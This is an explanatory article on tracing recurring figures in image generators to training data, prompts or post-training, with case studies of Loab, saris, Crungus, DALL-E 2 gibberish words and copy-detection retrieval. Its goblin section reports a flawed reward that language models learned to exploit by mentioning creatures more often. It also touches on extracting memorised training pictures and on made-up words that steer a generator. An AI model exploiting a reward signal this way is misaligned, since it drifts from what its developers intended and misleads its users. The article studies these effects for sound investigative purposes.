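# Tracing motifs in AI-generated images to training data: how it is done and what it shows about their meaning

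## How image generators learn from pictures, and what the test asks

In April 2022, the artist Steph Maj Swanson asked a text-to-image generator (a program that makes pictures from written descriptions) for the opposite of Marlon Brando, and then for the opposite of the picture it returned. The result showed a distraught-looking older woman with red triangles on her cheeks. Swanson named her Loab, and she kept appearing in the generator's pictures. People shared the images online as sightings of a creature living inside the model.

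A motif is a figure, object, face or composition that recurs across generated images. Its imputed meaning is the persona, message or intention that viewers read into it. One way to check such a reading is to see whether the motif merely reproduces something common in the training set, the captioned pictures from which the generator learned. Whether this check can settle anything depends on how a generator learns from those pictures and makes new ones.

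### Training on noise

The generators at issue are mostly diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave a simple training recipe. One round of it goes like this:

1. Take a picture $x_0$ from the training set.
2. Pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, and draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the picture.
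3. Mix the two: $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so a late step means a very noisy picture.
4. Have the network guess the noise from the mixture and the step number.
5. Measure the squared error, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$, and adjust the network's weights slightly to shrink it.

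On the schedule that Ho and his co-authors chose, the picture is at about 0.6% of its original strength by step 1,000. A text-to-image model is trained the same way, except that the network also receives the caption and so learns which guesses go with which words.

In these five steps, a training picture affects the model only through small changes to the weights, and no step stores the picture itself. The weights don't have room for much more. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a text-to-image model, the forerunner of Stable Diffusion, that has 1.45 billion parameters and learned from some 400 million captioned pictures, or fewer than four parameters per picture.

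The guess that minimises the squared error is an average over all the noise that could have led to the mixture, weighted by how likely each case is. In each pass through the data, a face that appears in a hundred thousand training pictures influences that average a hundred thousand times, compared with once for a face that appears in a single picture. This is the reason for suspecting common pictures first when a motif recurs, but it is only a presumption, because networks sometimes reproduce particular pictures closely.

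### From noise to a picture

Generation runs the process backwards. The program starts with pure noise, which it generates from a number called the seed. The network estimates the noise in the image, the program removes a portion of that estimate, and the cycle repeats until a clean picture remains. Ho and his co-authors' sampler also adds a little fresh noise after every step except the last. DDIM, a popular later sampler, can run without adding any, so the starting noise, the prompt and the settings determine the result. An investigator who knows all three can repeat a generation exactly and then change one thing at a time. This requires the seed, which people who post strange pictures online often leave out.

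A second network, the text encoder, turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. Cross-attention layers then connect each word to regions of the emerging picture.

On its own this connection steers the picture rather weakly. The usual remedy is the guidance method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. In a random share of training rounds they blank out the condition (the caption, in a text-to-image model), so that one network learns to guess the noise both with a caption (the conditional prediction) and without one (the unconditional prediction). At each step of generation the program computes both and combines them:

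$$\text{guided prediction} = \text{unconditional} + w \times (\text{conditional} - \text{unconditional})$$

(Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight one smaller than this $w$.) The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes. At $w = 0$ the program ignores the prompt, at $w = 1$ it uses the conditional prediction unchanged, and above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's effect. Rombach and his co-authors set the scale to 10 for the pictures they chose to display. Raising the weight also makes the samples less varied. In a toy example with three classes, Ho and Salimans show the samples of each class crowding into a smaller region, away from the other classes, as the weight rises. Ten similar faces from one strongly guided prompt are therefore weak evidence of anything unusual.

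A negative $w$ reverses the push, steering samples away from the prompt. *ContrastiveCFG* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the target distribution for such sampling as the ordinary probability of a picture divided by a power of the probability that the unwanted prompt fits it. Suppose two pictures look nothing like Marlon Brando, but the chance that "Brando" fits is one in a thousand for the first and one in a million for the second. With the power set to 1, the division favours the second picture a thousandfold, although to a human viewer both already meet the request. The push can carry samples into regions where the training data are thin, or outside the data.

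In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) describe the same flaw, a force that grows with distance from the unwanted concept when it should fade. In their one-dimensional test, the method missed its target distribution completely. They add that the failure may be less stark in real pictures, which have many dimensions.

Most software offers a milder variant called a negative prompt, which replaces the unconditional prediction with the prediction for the unwanted text. *VSF* (2025) gives the same formula for newer flow-matching models, which predict a direction of travel instead of the noise. The user normally still supplies a positive prompt to say what the picture should contain, which is missing from a bare request for the opposite of something.

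### Embeddings, CLIP and "latent space"

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a picture or a text, arranged so that similar items lie close together. The best-known system for making embeddings is CLIP, which has one encoder that makes them from pictures and another that makes them from text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. Each round of training used 32,768 of these pairs, and moved the embeddings of true pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

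Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder for its prompts, and the encoder can capture a word but miss its negation. Koulischer and his co-authors report that if a prompt asks for a gentleman of the 1800s without a moustache, he will almost certainly have one.

"Latent space" is a less consistent term. In Rombach's work, it means specifically the space of pictures compressed by an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and restores them. The autoencoder shrinks each side of a picture by a factor such as 8, so a picture 512 pixels square becomes a grid 64 cells square, and the diffusion model works on that grid. Each point in this space is only a compressed picture. Ho, Jain and Abbeel, however, use "latents" to mean the noisy intermediate stages of generation.

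Popular accounts of Loab mean something else, a map of concepts on which a character has a location and neighbours. The closest real equivalent is an embedding space. Saying that a figure "lives next to" violent imagery in that space means only that an encoder gives the two sets of pictures similar numbers, which may well be true of a given figure.

### What the training set contains

Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion web pictures with captions. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collected image tags that had alt text, the short description a page can attach to a picture for screen readers and search engines. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. Then they used CLIP to score how well each text matched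 its picture, and discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This removed about 90% of roughly 50 billion candidates. The published list contains web addresses, captions and scores, but not the pictures themselves.

No person chose what went into the dataset, and some sites supplied far more pairs than others. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp count nearly 155 million pairs from Pinterest, about one in forty, along with 140 million from the shop platform Shopify and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations. Shop owners tend to write alt text so that their goods rank well in searches, so many captions describe the pictures poorly. The contents also depended on the cut-off. If the LAION team had raised it by 0.01, more than 937 million pairs would have dropped out.

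"Common in the training set" means common among captioned web pictures that CLIP scored highly. A type of face can be rare on the street but common in product photographs, so viewers can't reliably tell from how unfamiliar a motif looks whether it was rare in the training data.

### Five explanations for a recurring motif

When the same figure keeps coming back, at least five explanations compete:

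1. The model has memorised one training picture and reproduces it closely.
2. The motif follows a pattern common to many training pictures and copies none of them in particular.
3. The model has combined parts that it learned separately, say a face, a skin condition and a style of lighting, into a whole that no training picture contains.
4. The prompting procedure or the text encoder brought the motif about.
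5. Post-training did, meaning later tuning of the finished model on selected examples, ratings or rewards.

The prompting procedure can itself add objects to a picture. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, ran Stable Diffusion for 30 steps on a prompt that produced no glasses. When they applied "glasses" as a negative prompt during the first three steps only, glasses appeared in the finished picture. They propose that subtracting an object's features from a plain background leaves a trace shaped like the object. The model's tendency to produce natural-looking pictures then fills in the trace, and because successive noise guesses resemble one another, the object persists once it has begun to form. The paper illustrates this with a few cases, so it shows that the effect exists but not how often it occurs. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting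 for Creative Generation* (2025) uses the effect, accumulating negative prompts to push a model away from its conventional pictures.

Post-training can narrow a model's output in a way that a search of the full training set would miss. LAION's developers built a program that predicts how attractive people will find a picture, and published subsets of the data that scored well. Buschek and Thorp report that Midjourney, a commercial generator, tuned its model on one such subset of 600 million images. They also report that the program was trained partly on ratings of AI-generated pictures, and that a handful of users gave most of those ratings. If those users liked a certain kind of face, the tuned model may produce it far more often than its share of the 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B would suggest.

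The training-data test is best at identifying memorisation. If a search finds a picture that matches the motif even in its accidental details, the other explanations are largely unnecessary. The test can also support the common-pattern explanation if someone counts how often the pattern occurs instead of stopping at a few similar pictures. It cannot by itself distinguish a new combination of parts from an effect of prompting or post-training, because in all of these cases the search may find only fragments of the motif. Telling them apart requires experiments on the generator, such as changing the seed, wording and guidance weight, or running the same prompts through the model as it was before post-training.

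The explanations can also be true together. A negative prompt weight may push the model away from one thing and into a pattern that is very common in the training data. The data then explain what the figure looks like, and the prompt why it appeared on that occasion.

### Three separate questions

People arguing about a motif tend to confuse three questions: where it came from, whether the model represents it as one thing, and what it means to viewers. Each question needs its own evidence.

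A motif's origin depends on the training pictures, the prompt and the model's tuning, but a search of the training set directly examines only the pictures.

Representation concerns the inside of the network. Ban and his co-authors map where in a picture the word "glasses" has its influence at each step, and find that it settles on the face. That suggests the model handles glasses as a unit attached to a word. A figure that no caption ever named has no word to trace in this way. Its repeated appearance is weak evidence of a single representation, since a stable set of separate tendencies (older woman, red cheeks, dim room) would produce the same face without any one component that stands for her. A common origin isn't enough evidence either, because a model could learn a cartoon character from a million pictures as one unified representation or as a collection of separate parts.

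Viewers give an image its meaning, and facts about training data bear on that meaning only when it includes a claim about origin. For example, if a viewer says the model invented the woman in a generated image, an old photograph of the same woman in the training set would refute that claim, but it would have no bearing on whether she is frightening.

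## Recurring figures and the explanations offered for them

Loab is the best known of the strange figures that users of image generators reported in 2022, and people have made the least progress in tracing its origin. They have made more progress with the women in saris that DALL-E mini drew when it received no prompt, a hairy monster called Crungus, and two nonsense words that made DALL-E 2 draw birds. People with access to the training process have traced only one motif to its cause, and it appeared in text rather than images. OpenAI's language models mentioned goblins increasingly often in their answers in 2025 and 2026.

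### Loab

Swanson told the story in a Twitter thread in September 2022, five months after making the first pictures. The first prompt was "Brando::-1", where "-1" gives the prompt a negative weight. The program returned a logo showing a city skyline and the lettering "DIGITA PNTICS". Swanson wondered whether the opposite of the logo would be a picture of Brando, entered "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1", and got several pictures of what looked like the same woman. One resembled an album cover with the word "loab" on it, which is where the name comes from.

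From then on, Swanson mostly used pictures as prompts. Tools that accept them typically turn each picture into an embedding and generate an image from a blend of the embeddings. Swanson combined a Loab picture with a friend's generated image of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels, added no text, and got scenes of gore, some with dismembered children. Swanson then combined the results with other pictures and repeated this for several rounds. By Swanson's account, Loab remained recognisable in almost all of the images and sometimes came back after she had disappeared. Swanson thought Loab was an "emergent island in the latent space" that the model reproduced more easily than most celebrities.

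Loab's persona grew as people retold the story. Pfefferkorn and Sunde (2023) point out in *'Haunted' AI* that the first picture in the thread shows a somewhat androgynous figure with stubble, yet Swanson called the figure a woman and the press followed. Commentators who saw her with the children called her a mother and were quick to blame her for their deaths, although the same pictures could show a mother grieving. A journalist at the Australian broadcaster ABC had GPT-3, a text model, answer questions as Loab, though nothing connects that model to the pictures. Swanson has said that Loab isn't really haunted.

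The most discussed technical explanation is geometric. Matthew Skala, who has a doctorate in computer science, proposed it on Twitter, and the journalist Max Read brought it to a wider audience. Full-Stack Media Ecology's *The Helens of Baskerville* illustrates it with an oval. For nearly any point inside the oval, the farthest point of the oval is close to one of the two tips, so many starting points lead to the same two small areas. Similarly, in any region without dents or holes, the point farthest from a given start is always at an extremity. If the pictures that a generator can make fill a region of this kind, then moving as far as possible from "Brando", "calculator" or "cathedral" could lead to the same corner.

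How well this works depends on the shape of the region. A square has four corners and a cube has eight, and each added dimension doubles the number. A cube in 500 dimensions has about $3 \times 10^{150}$ corners, so different starting points will hardly ever share one. Full-Stack Media Ecology concedes that the number of extremities could be very large. On a sphere the argument fails altogether, because every point has its own opposite. The squared distance between two vectors is

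$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a \cdot b,$$

and if the lengths are fixed, it is greatest when $b$ points exactly the other way from $a$. Desai and Vasconcelos, in *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling*, derive this result for the noise predictions of a diffusion model: under a limit on length, the prediction farthest from that of a given prompt is the same vector reversed. Two prompts with different predictions then have different opposites, and nothing converges. CLIP's cosine similarity also ignores length, which in effect puts all its embeddings on a sphere. Skala's argument can survive this if real pictures occupy only an elongated patch of the sphere, but that is a claim about the data that someone would have to measure. Negative weighting doesn't look for the farthest point in any case, only for pictures that the prompt fits badly.

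Donald Watts, another Twitter user, raised a more basic objection in a comment that Full-Stack Media Ecology added to the post. Loab came from a single negative prompt, and Swanson then combined her with other images, so a theory of why many negative prompts lead to one place explains something that nobody observed. Watts thought the notable part was her persistence, and he suspected that the model had overfitted to her, meaning that it had learned some training material too closely. Read also quotes Skala as saying that his own idea doesn't explain why the convergence should end in Loab in particular or why she is so unpleasant, only that whatever is there "has to look like *something*".

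Read offers a plainer explanation for the persistence, which is that parts of a picture of a creepy-looking woman will keep showing up if someone keeps combining it with other pictures. He also notes that many of the disturbing images in the thread don't look much like Loab, so viewers may have seen her in some of them because they expected to. Swanson also had at least a thousand images to choose from. The thread mentions that Loab came through very consistently in a new tool that makes variations of a picture with Stable Diffusion, a different model. The user of such a tool supplies the picture, so her appearance there is little evidence of what that model had learned.

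Read suggests that developers optimise generators for pleasant images, so the opposite of a prompt tends to be unpleasant. This might explain the woman's distress, but it fits the bloody crossings less well, since Swanson made those by moving towards pictures rather than away from them. The crossings may be gory because a face with inflamed skin and an anguished look has an embedding close to those of pictures of injuries.

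Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, gives some idea of what pushing an open model strongly away from a face can produce. He tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards Marilyn Monroe's looks, using 52 generated pictures and never her name. He then prompted for opposite features and put Monroe's features in the negative prompt. Without the tuning, the pictures broke down into what he calls "eldritch" forms. With it, they stayed coherent but looked subtly wrong. The eeriness came partly from the prompt, which asked for sunken eyes, skeletal features and an otherworldly look. Still, the contrast between the two versions suggests that a little tuning can change what such a push produces, and Loab's generator may have been heavily tuned.

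Nobody knows how Loab originated, because Swanson has never named the program that generated her. No account of Loab reports a search of a training set for her face, and an investigator wouldn't know which set to search. Someone could search LAION-5B, but a match would be hard to interpret without knowing whether the program was trained on that dataset. Pfefferkorn and Sunde conclude that "we can only speculate" about how she came about.

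Another possibility is that Loab is something like a default face. "DIGITA" and "PNTICS" are not words. If a prompt has little effect on the model, the guidance formula has little difference to multiply, and even a negative weight leaves the picture close to what the generator makes with no prompt. The ordinary words "skyline" and "logo" are evidence against this explanation. If the program were known, running it a few dozen times on an empty prompt would be a fair and easy test.

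### The women in saris

Users of another generator, DALL-E mini, did run it on empty prompts, though for fun. Boris Dayma and others built this small, free program in imitation of OpenAI's DALL-E, and Dayma renamed it Craiyon in June 2022. According to Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*, one network encodes the caption and a second predicts the picture one coded piece at a time, so the program isn't a diffusion model.

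That same month Pixtrameda (2022), in *What do you get when you DON'T give it a prompt?*, asked users of the program's forum to post the results of runs with no prompt. Fernando Marés replied that a woman in a sari had appeared in every result since he began trying days earlier. Users also noticed circular patterns, a lot of orange, abstract art and writing that resembled an Indian script. Gizmodo's *DALL-E Mini Is Obsessed With Women in Saris* reports ten more runs with no prompt, each with at least one woman in a sari. Each run returned a grid of pictures, so this finding is weaker than Gizmodo's summary that the program produced "the same thing every time".

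The meanings that people read into the pictures were fairly light-hearted. Pixtrameda wondered whether the blank runs showed some esoteric picture of the void, or what the AI would do if left to itself. The explanations were more down to earth:

- Dayma, whom ZME Science's *This DALL-E mini AI can create original digital paintings of anything* quotes, thought that such pictures might have been frequent in the data, "maybe also with short captions". A prompt of no characters would then resemble the captions of those pictures.
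- Forum users guessed that many of the training pictures had no caption at all. Another idea, in the thread *Empty string input result*, was that the woman happened to lie near the default values of the space in which the model represents pictures.
- Michael Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, doubted that saris were overrepresented, since datasets usually contain too few pictures of people who aren't white. He suspected the filtering. Many datasets strip out text that isn't English, which could delete a Hindi caption and leave its picture behind with no text.

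Dayma and Cook disagree less than it seems. The result of a blank prompt depends on how common saris are among pictures with short or missing captions. Saris could be common there but rare in the dataset as a whole, which is what Cook's filter would produce.

The two conjectures need different checks. If Dayma is right, saris should be more common among the short captions than among the long ones. Testing Cook's idea would require looking at the pictures with empty captions, because on his account the relevant text is gone and a search for the word "sari" would miss them. *DALL·E mini*, the developers' project report, lists the sources of the training data, including Conceptual Captions, with 3 million captioned pictures, and Conceptual 12M, with 12 million. These datasets are small for this field, and an outsider could have done much of the counting. Gizmodo reported at the time that neither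 idea had been proven, and no published count seems to have followed, so the training data remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the sari pictures.

A generator can produce a stock picture even when the prompt isn't empty. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) studied this in Midjourney in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. They wrote prompts that the model was unlikely to know, sorted the results by eye, and found ten pictures that recurred across unrelated prompts. For example, "pagpag", the Tagalog word for a dish of scavenged leftovers, produced a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. To look for such pictures in ordinary users' prompts, they then grouped images by visual similarity and kept the groups whose prompts had little in common. The published dataset of candidates holds 757,728 pictures from 189,432 prompts.

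The study's explanation is that when a prompt has no strong associations, the model produces generic or frequent patterns. The study shows that default images exist, but it can't show that they are frequent in Midjourney's training data, which are secret. It also suggests that the defaults acquire meaning from viewers, who tend to find a connection between an unusual phrase they typed and the attractive, mysterious picture they received. One way to check whether a figure belongs to a phrase is to type a few unrelated phrases and see whether it still appears.

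### Crungus

Days after the first reports of saris, Guy Kelly, a voice actor who streams on Twitch, typed "crungus" into the same program. TweakTown's *AI creates images of new horrifying demon* reports that he said he had made the word up, and that he asked his followers why it produced a set of demonic pictures. The pictures all showed a similar hairy, snarling humanoid. People soon treated the figure as a digital cryptid, a creature like the Loch Ness monster that lives in the model.

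Krampus, the horned, shaggy figure of Alpine folklore, was an obvious candidate, because the name differs from "crungus" by a few letters and Krampus masks look very similar to the crungus pictures. When users tested this by typing "Krampus", the program returned different pictures. This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the program treats "crungus" as a misspelling and draws the same thing. Krampus could still have been a partial influence, because a model can associate a new word with several known words at once, though many people took the test to rule it out entirely. Kelly himself thought of the ending "-rungus", which recalls Oderus Urungus, a heavy metal performer with a monstrous costume, and perhaps also "orc".

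The word may not have been new either. Aya Data's *Digital Cryptids* relays a finding by New Scientist that Urban Dictionary, a site where users define slang, had an entry for Crungus as a monster. The entry shows that the word was in use, but not that the training set contained pictures captioned with it. Searching the captions of the known datasets for "crungus" could test this and would be much easier than searching for a face, but no account of the case reports anyone doing it.

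The figure could still be explained if the search found nothing, because invented words can produce consistent pictures even when no training caption contains them. In a second study, Fraser built 200 nonsense words from clusters of sounds that English speakers tend to associate with a meaning, such as the "sn-" of "sniff", "snout" and "sneeze". He entered them into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and scored how consistent the pictures for each word were, with 1 as the maximum. The invented words averaged 0.371 and random strings 0.209. Three of the words ("snudgeoid", "crashax" and "broomix") scored 1, and Fraser reports that none of them occurred in the training data. "Crungus" starts with "cr-", one of the clusters on his list.

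That average is still low, so a typical nonsense word produces no recurring figure. "Crungus" was a lucky find, and people post their lucky finds and forget the dull words they tried before. Fraser also used a different type of model with a different text encoder, so his study is evidence only that such a thing can happen.

According to an unsourced claim, Crungus vanished in 2023, when the second version of Craiyon came out. If this is true, the association between the word and the monster depended on the weights or data of one version, roughly as one would expect of an accident of training. The disappearance would not help to decide between Krampus, Urungus and the sound of the word as explanations.

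### The bird words of DALL-E 2

A few weeks before Crungus, *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022) made the bolder claim that nonsense words in DALL-E 2's pictures formed a hidden vocabulary. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator of that year, was bad at lettering, and the signs and captions in its pictures were mostly gibberish. Daras and Dimakis used this gibberish as prompts. When they asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, the picture contained "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". As prompts, the first produced vegetables and the second produced birds. A picture of two whales talking about food contained "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", which produced seafood.

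"Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2" concluded that the model seemed to have developed a hidden vocabulary, and suggested that the farmers in one generated image were discussing birds that had got into their vegetables. A longer phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", appeared to mean bugs. When the prompt put "eating" between the words that seemed to mean birds and this phrase, some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs.

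The paper reports uneven results. The phrase thought to mean bugs produced bugs or pests in about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest. Much of the gibberish produced nothing consistent when it was fed back to the model, and robust examples were hard to find. Prompts for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" in various styles always produced something that flies, but sometimes it was an insect rather than a bird.

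The analyst Benjamin Hilton replied that words in a language should keep their meaning in longer prompts. But when he added "3d render" to the bug phrase, he got sea-related things. His best guess, according to Vice's *Image Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*, was random chance. He thought the researchers had been lucky with the whales. The Independent reports, however, that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" gave birds every time, and he agreed that the claim had some merit in that case.

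The philosopher Raphaël Millière offered an explanation for that exception. DALL-E 2 used CLIP's text encoder, which processes text as tokens, the words or fragments of words produced by a procedure called byte-pair encoding. The procedure builds its set of tokens by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. Frequent words such as "bird" end up as one token, while rare words remain in pieces.

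Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, notes that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" shares its initial tokens with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names for the swift and weaverbird families. Their first letters, "apo" and "plo", make up most of "Apoploe". In training, the encoder processed these fragments in captions of bird pictures and adjusted their embeddings accordingly. Common words have their own tokens, so such fragments occur mainly in rare words like these Latin names, and a few hundred captions containing the names could strongly affect how the encoder represents the fragments. When the same fragments appear side by side in a new word, the encoder may well give that word an embedding close to those of bird names. Daras and Dimakis had guessed that the phrase's embedding lay close to that of "bird", and Millière's account adds a reason why it should.

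Millière also built words to test whether they would produce the intended images. He spliced the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for birds into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds. Invented names in the style of scientific Latin produced images of organisms, and "Woldenbüchel" produced views of a German or Austrian village. One spliced word that produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 produced mushrooms in DALL-E mini, which splits text differently and was trained on different data. Other words produced the intended images in both models.

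These examples make it likely that fragments can steer a picture, but they don't prove that "apo" and "plo" were responsible in the original case, and Millière writes only that they may be part of the cause. Proving it would require replacing those fragments with others and finding that the birds disappear. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* reports that removing single characters from the gibberish changed the pictures in quite specific ways, which is consistent with the idea but doesn't show that those two fragments produced the birds. It also warns that the pictures people shared were a selection, and that outsiders could not examine the model. *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary* relays a guess that the fragments of the bug phrase appear with bugs in half of their occurrences in the training set and with other animals in the rest, but nobody outside OpenAI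 could check this without the training captions.

The tracing therefore reached the text encoder but not the training data, though it still changes what an investigator should look for. The string "Apoploe vesrreaitais" may well appear in no caption, and a search for it would then find nothing even if the birds came from ordinary captioned photographs of swifts and weavers.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's investigation of its language models' habit of mentioning goblins, for which it could examine its own training data. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of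 "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI did not investigate further until GPT-5.4 brought a larger one. To people who noticed the habit, it looked like a personal fondness of the model's.

The first real clue was that the goblins were concentrated in Nerdy, one of several personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy was instructed to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly.

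The uneven spread alone didn't establish the cause, since the instruction to be playful could have produced goblins without any fault in the training. So the staff examined reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a reward signal scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the answers containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

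The goblins that appeared outside Nerdy still had to be explained. OpenAI tracked the mentions over the course of training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instruction, although the reward applied only with it. Reusing the model's own answers in training probably contributed. Developers often train a model, or its successor, to imitate answers the model has generated. If the rewarded answers contain goblins, the next round of training material does too, and the habit strengthens each time. A search of the material that GPT-5.5 had learned to imitate found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate.

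OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often after the withdrawal. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex. The evidence is good but incomplete, because it comes from the company that made the models, and OpenAI reports no experiment that trained the same model twice, once with the reward and once without.

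The main lesson for recurring pictures is that post-training can determine how often a motif appears. Goblins are common on the web, from folklore to fantasy games, so a search of the original training text would have found plenty of them. An investigator could easily have stopped there, having correctly explained how the models learned about goblins but not why they suddenly mentioned them so often. The same could happen with a recurring figure from an image generator, such as Midjourney, that is tuned on selected pictures.

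Investigators can find out by comparing settings, as OpenAI did. For images, this means counting how often the motif appears for different kinds of prompt, in each style preset, and in successive versions of the model. If the motif is much more common in one setting, the investigator can look there next. It is best to do this early. Anyone who had started with GPT-5.5 would have found goblins in a model that had no Nerdy personality, and could not have made the comparison that revealed the cause.

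## Searching the training set for look-alikes

To find out whether a figure such as Crungus comes from a training picture, an investigator has to compare it with millions or billions of pictures. The usual method is retrieval, in which a program turns every picture into an embedding and finds the training pictures whose embeddings are closest to those of the generated ones.

### How a search works

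A careful search has six steps:

1. Generate the motif with many seeds, keeping the prompt and settings fixed. Keep the pictures in which it fails to appear, since they show how reliably the prompt produces it.
2. Compute an embedding of each generated picture.
3. Look up the nearest training pictures for each embedding, say the closest 50.
4. Search the captions as well, using the words of the prompt and plain descriptions of the motif.
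5. Look at the pictures that come back.
6. Score the best candidates with an embedding designed to detect copies, and compare the scores with those of control pictures.

The pictures from step 1 can show signs of copying. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) generated 500 pictures per caption. They reasoned that different seeds normally give different pictures, so they predicted that the model had memorised a training picture if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical. A motif that keeps the same pose, framing and background across seeds is therefore a better candidate for copying than one that keeps only the same kind of face.

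Most tools score two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by cosine similarity, as CLIP does:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top line multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. For $a = (3,4)$ and $b = (4,3)$, the score is $(12+12)/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$.

A program can compare a query with every embedding if the set is small enough. ClickHouse, a database company, estimates that this takes seconds to minutes for 100 million embeddings. For all of LAION-5B, embeddings of 512 numbers each would fill about 12 terabytes. Searches on this scale use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which groups similar embeddings in advance and saves time by examining only the groups closest to the query. The search can miss the nearest picture if it is in a skipped group. Researchers can measure how often this happens by searching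 with cropped or recoloured copies of pictures known to be in the index and counting how often the originals come back.

A caption search can easily miss a source, because the caption of a copied picture may have little to do with the prompt. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) gave Stable Diffusion the caption "Hill Country Castle by R Del Angel". The closest training picture had a caption about a portrait of the golfer Ben Hogan, so a caption search for castles would not have found it. The generated picture had the same object and background as the training picture, but a different painting.

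### What different embeddings reflect

CLIP learned from captioned pictures, so it places two pictures close together if similar words would describe them. A CLIP search for Loab would probably return pictures of any older women with inflamed cheeks. DINO, another widely used system, learned from pictures without captions and compares them by their visual structure. It can match objects and layouts even where the pixels differ.

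Pizzi, Roy and colleagues built SSCD for a narrower purpose, which was to help photo-sharing platforms recognise pictures that moderators had already judged (*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, 2022). The network learns to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same picture (cropped, blurred, recoloured, or with text and emoji on top) and to keep the embeddings of different pictures apart. Pizzi and colleagues count two pictures as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source, so two photographs of the same woman taken a second apart are not copies.

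Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained an embedding called CSD to match images by style, using 511,921 LAION pictures with tags for artists, media and movements (*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*). They left out the blurring and colour changes usually applied to training images, because these teach a network to ignore style.

The two studies led by Somepalli compared these embeddings on several tasks:

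| Embedding | Finding an object pasted into another picture | Finding pictures of the same thing | Finding a painting by the same artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 20 | 62 | 52 |
| DINO | 46 | 29 | 44 |
| SSCD | 67 | 31 | 36 |
| CSD | not tested | not tested | 56 |

The first two columns give mean average precision, which reaches 100 if all the correct pictures rank above all the wrong ones. DINO compares pictures piece by piece in these columns. The last column gives the percentage of paintings whose nearest neighbour is by the same artist, which would be 0.09% by chance.

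CLIP did best at finding pictures of the same thing and worst at finding pasted objects. The public search tools for LAION relied on CLIP. Such a tool is good for seeing what kinds of picture resemble a motif, but it can easily miss a training picture from which the model copied one piece. Rescoring a CLIP shortlist with SSCD can't recover a picture that CLIP left out, so an investigator with enough computing power would run a separate SSCD search over the whole set.

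The scores also need some calibration. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used SSCD to remove duplicates from a training set of about 100 million pictures. Most pictures scored below 0.5 against their nearest neighbour. In the samples they inspected, pairs above 0.75 were consistently near-copies, while pairs below it were related but visibly different, such as photographs from the same series. The exceptions were pictures made from templates. Two bar charts with the same design but different data scored 0.92, and two quotations printed beside the same portrait scored 0.91. A motif with a standard layout, such as an album cover or a film poster, could score highly for the same reason.

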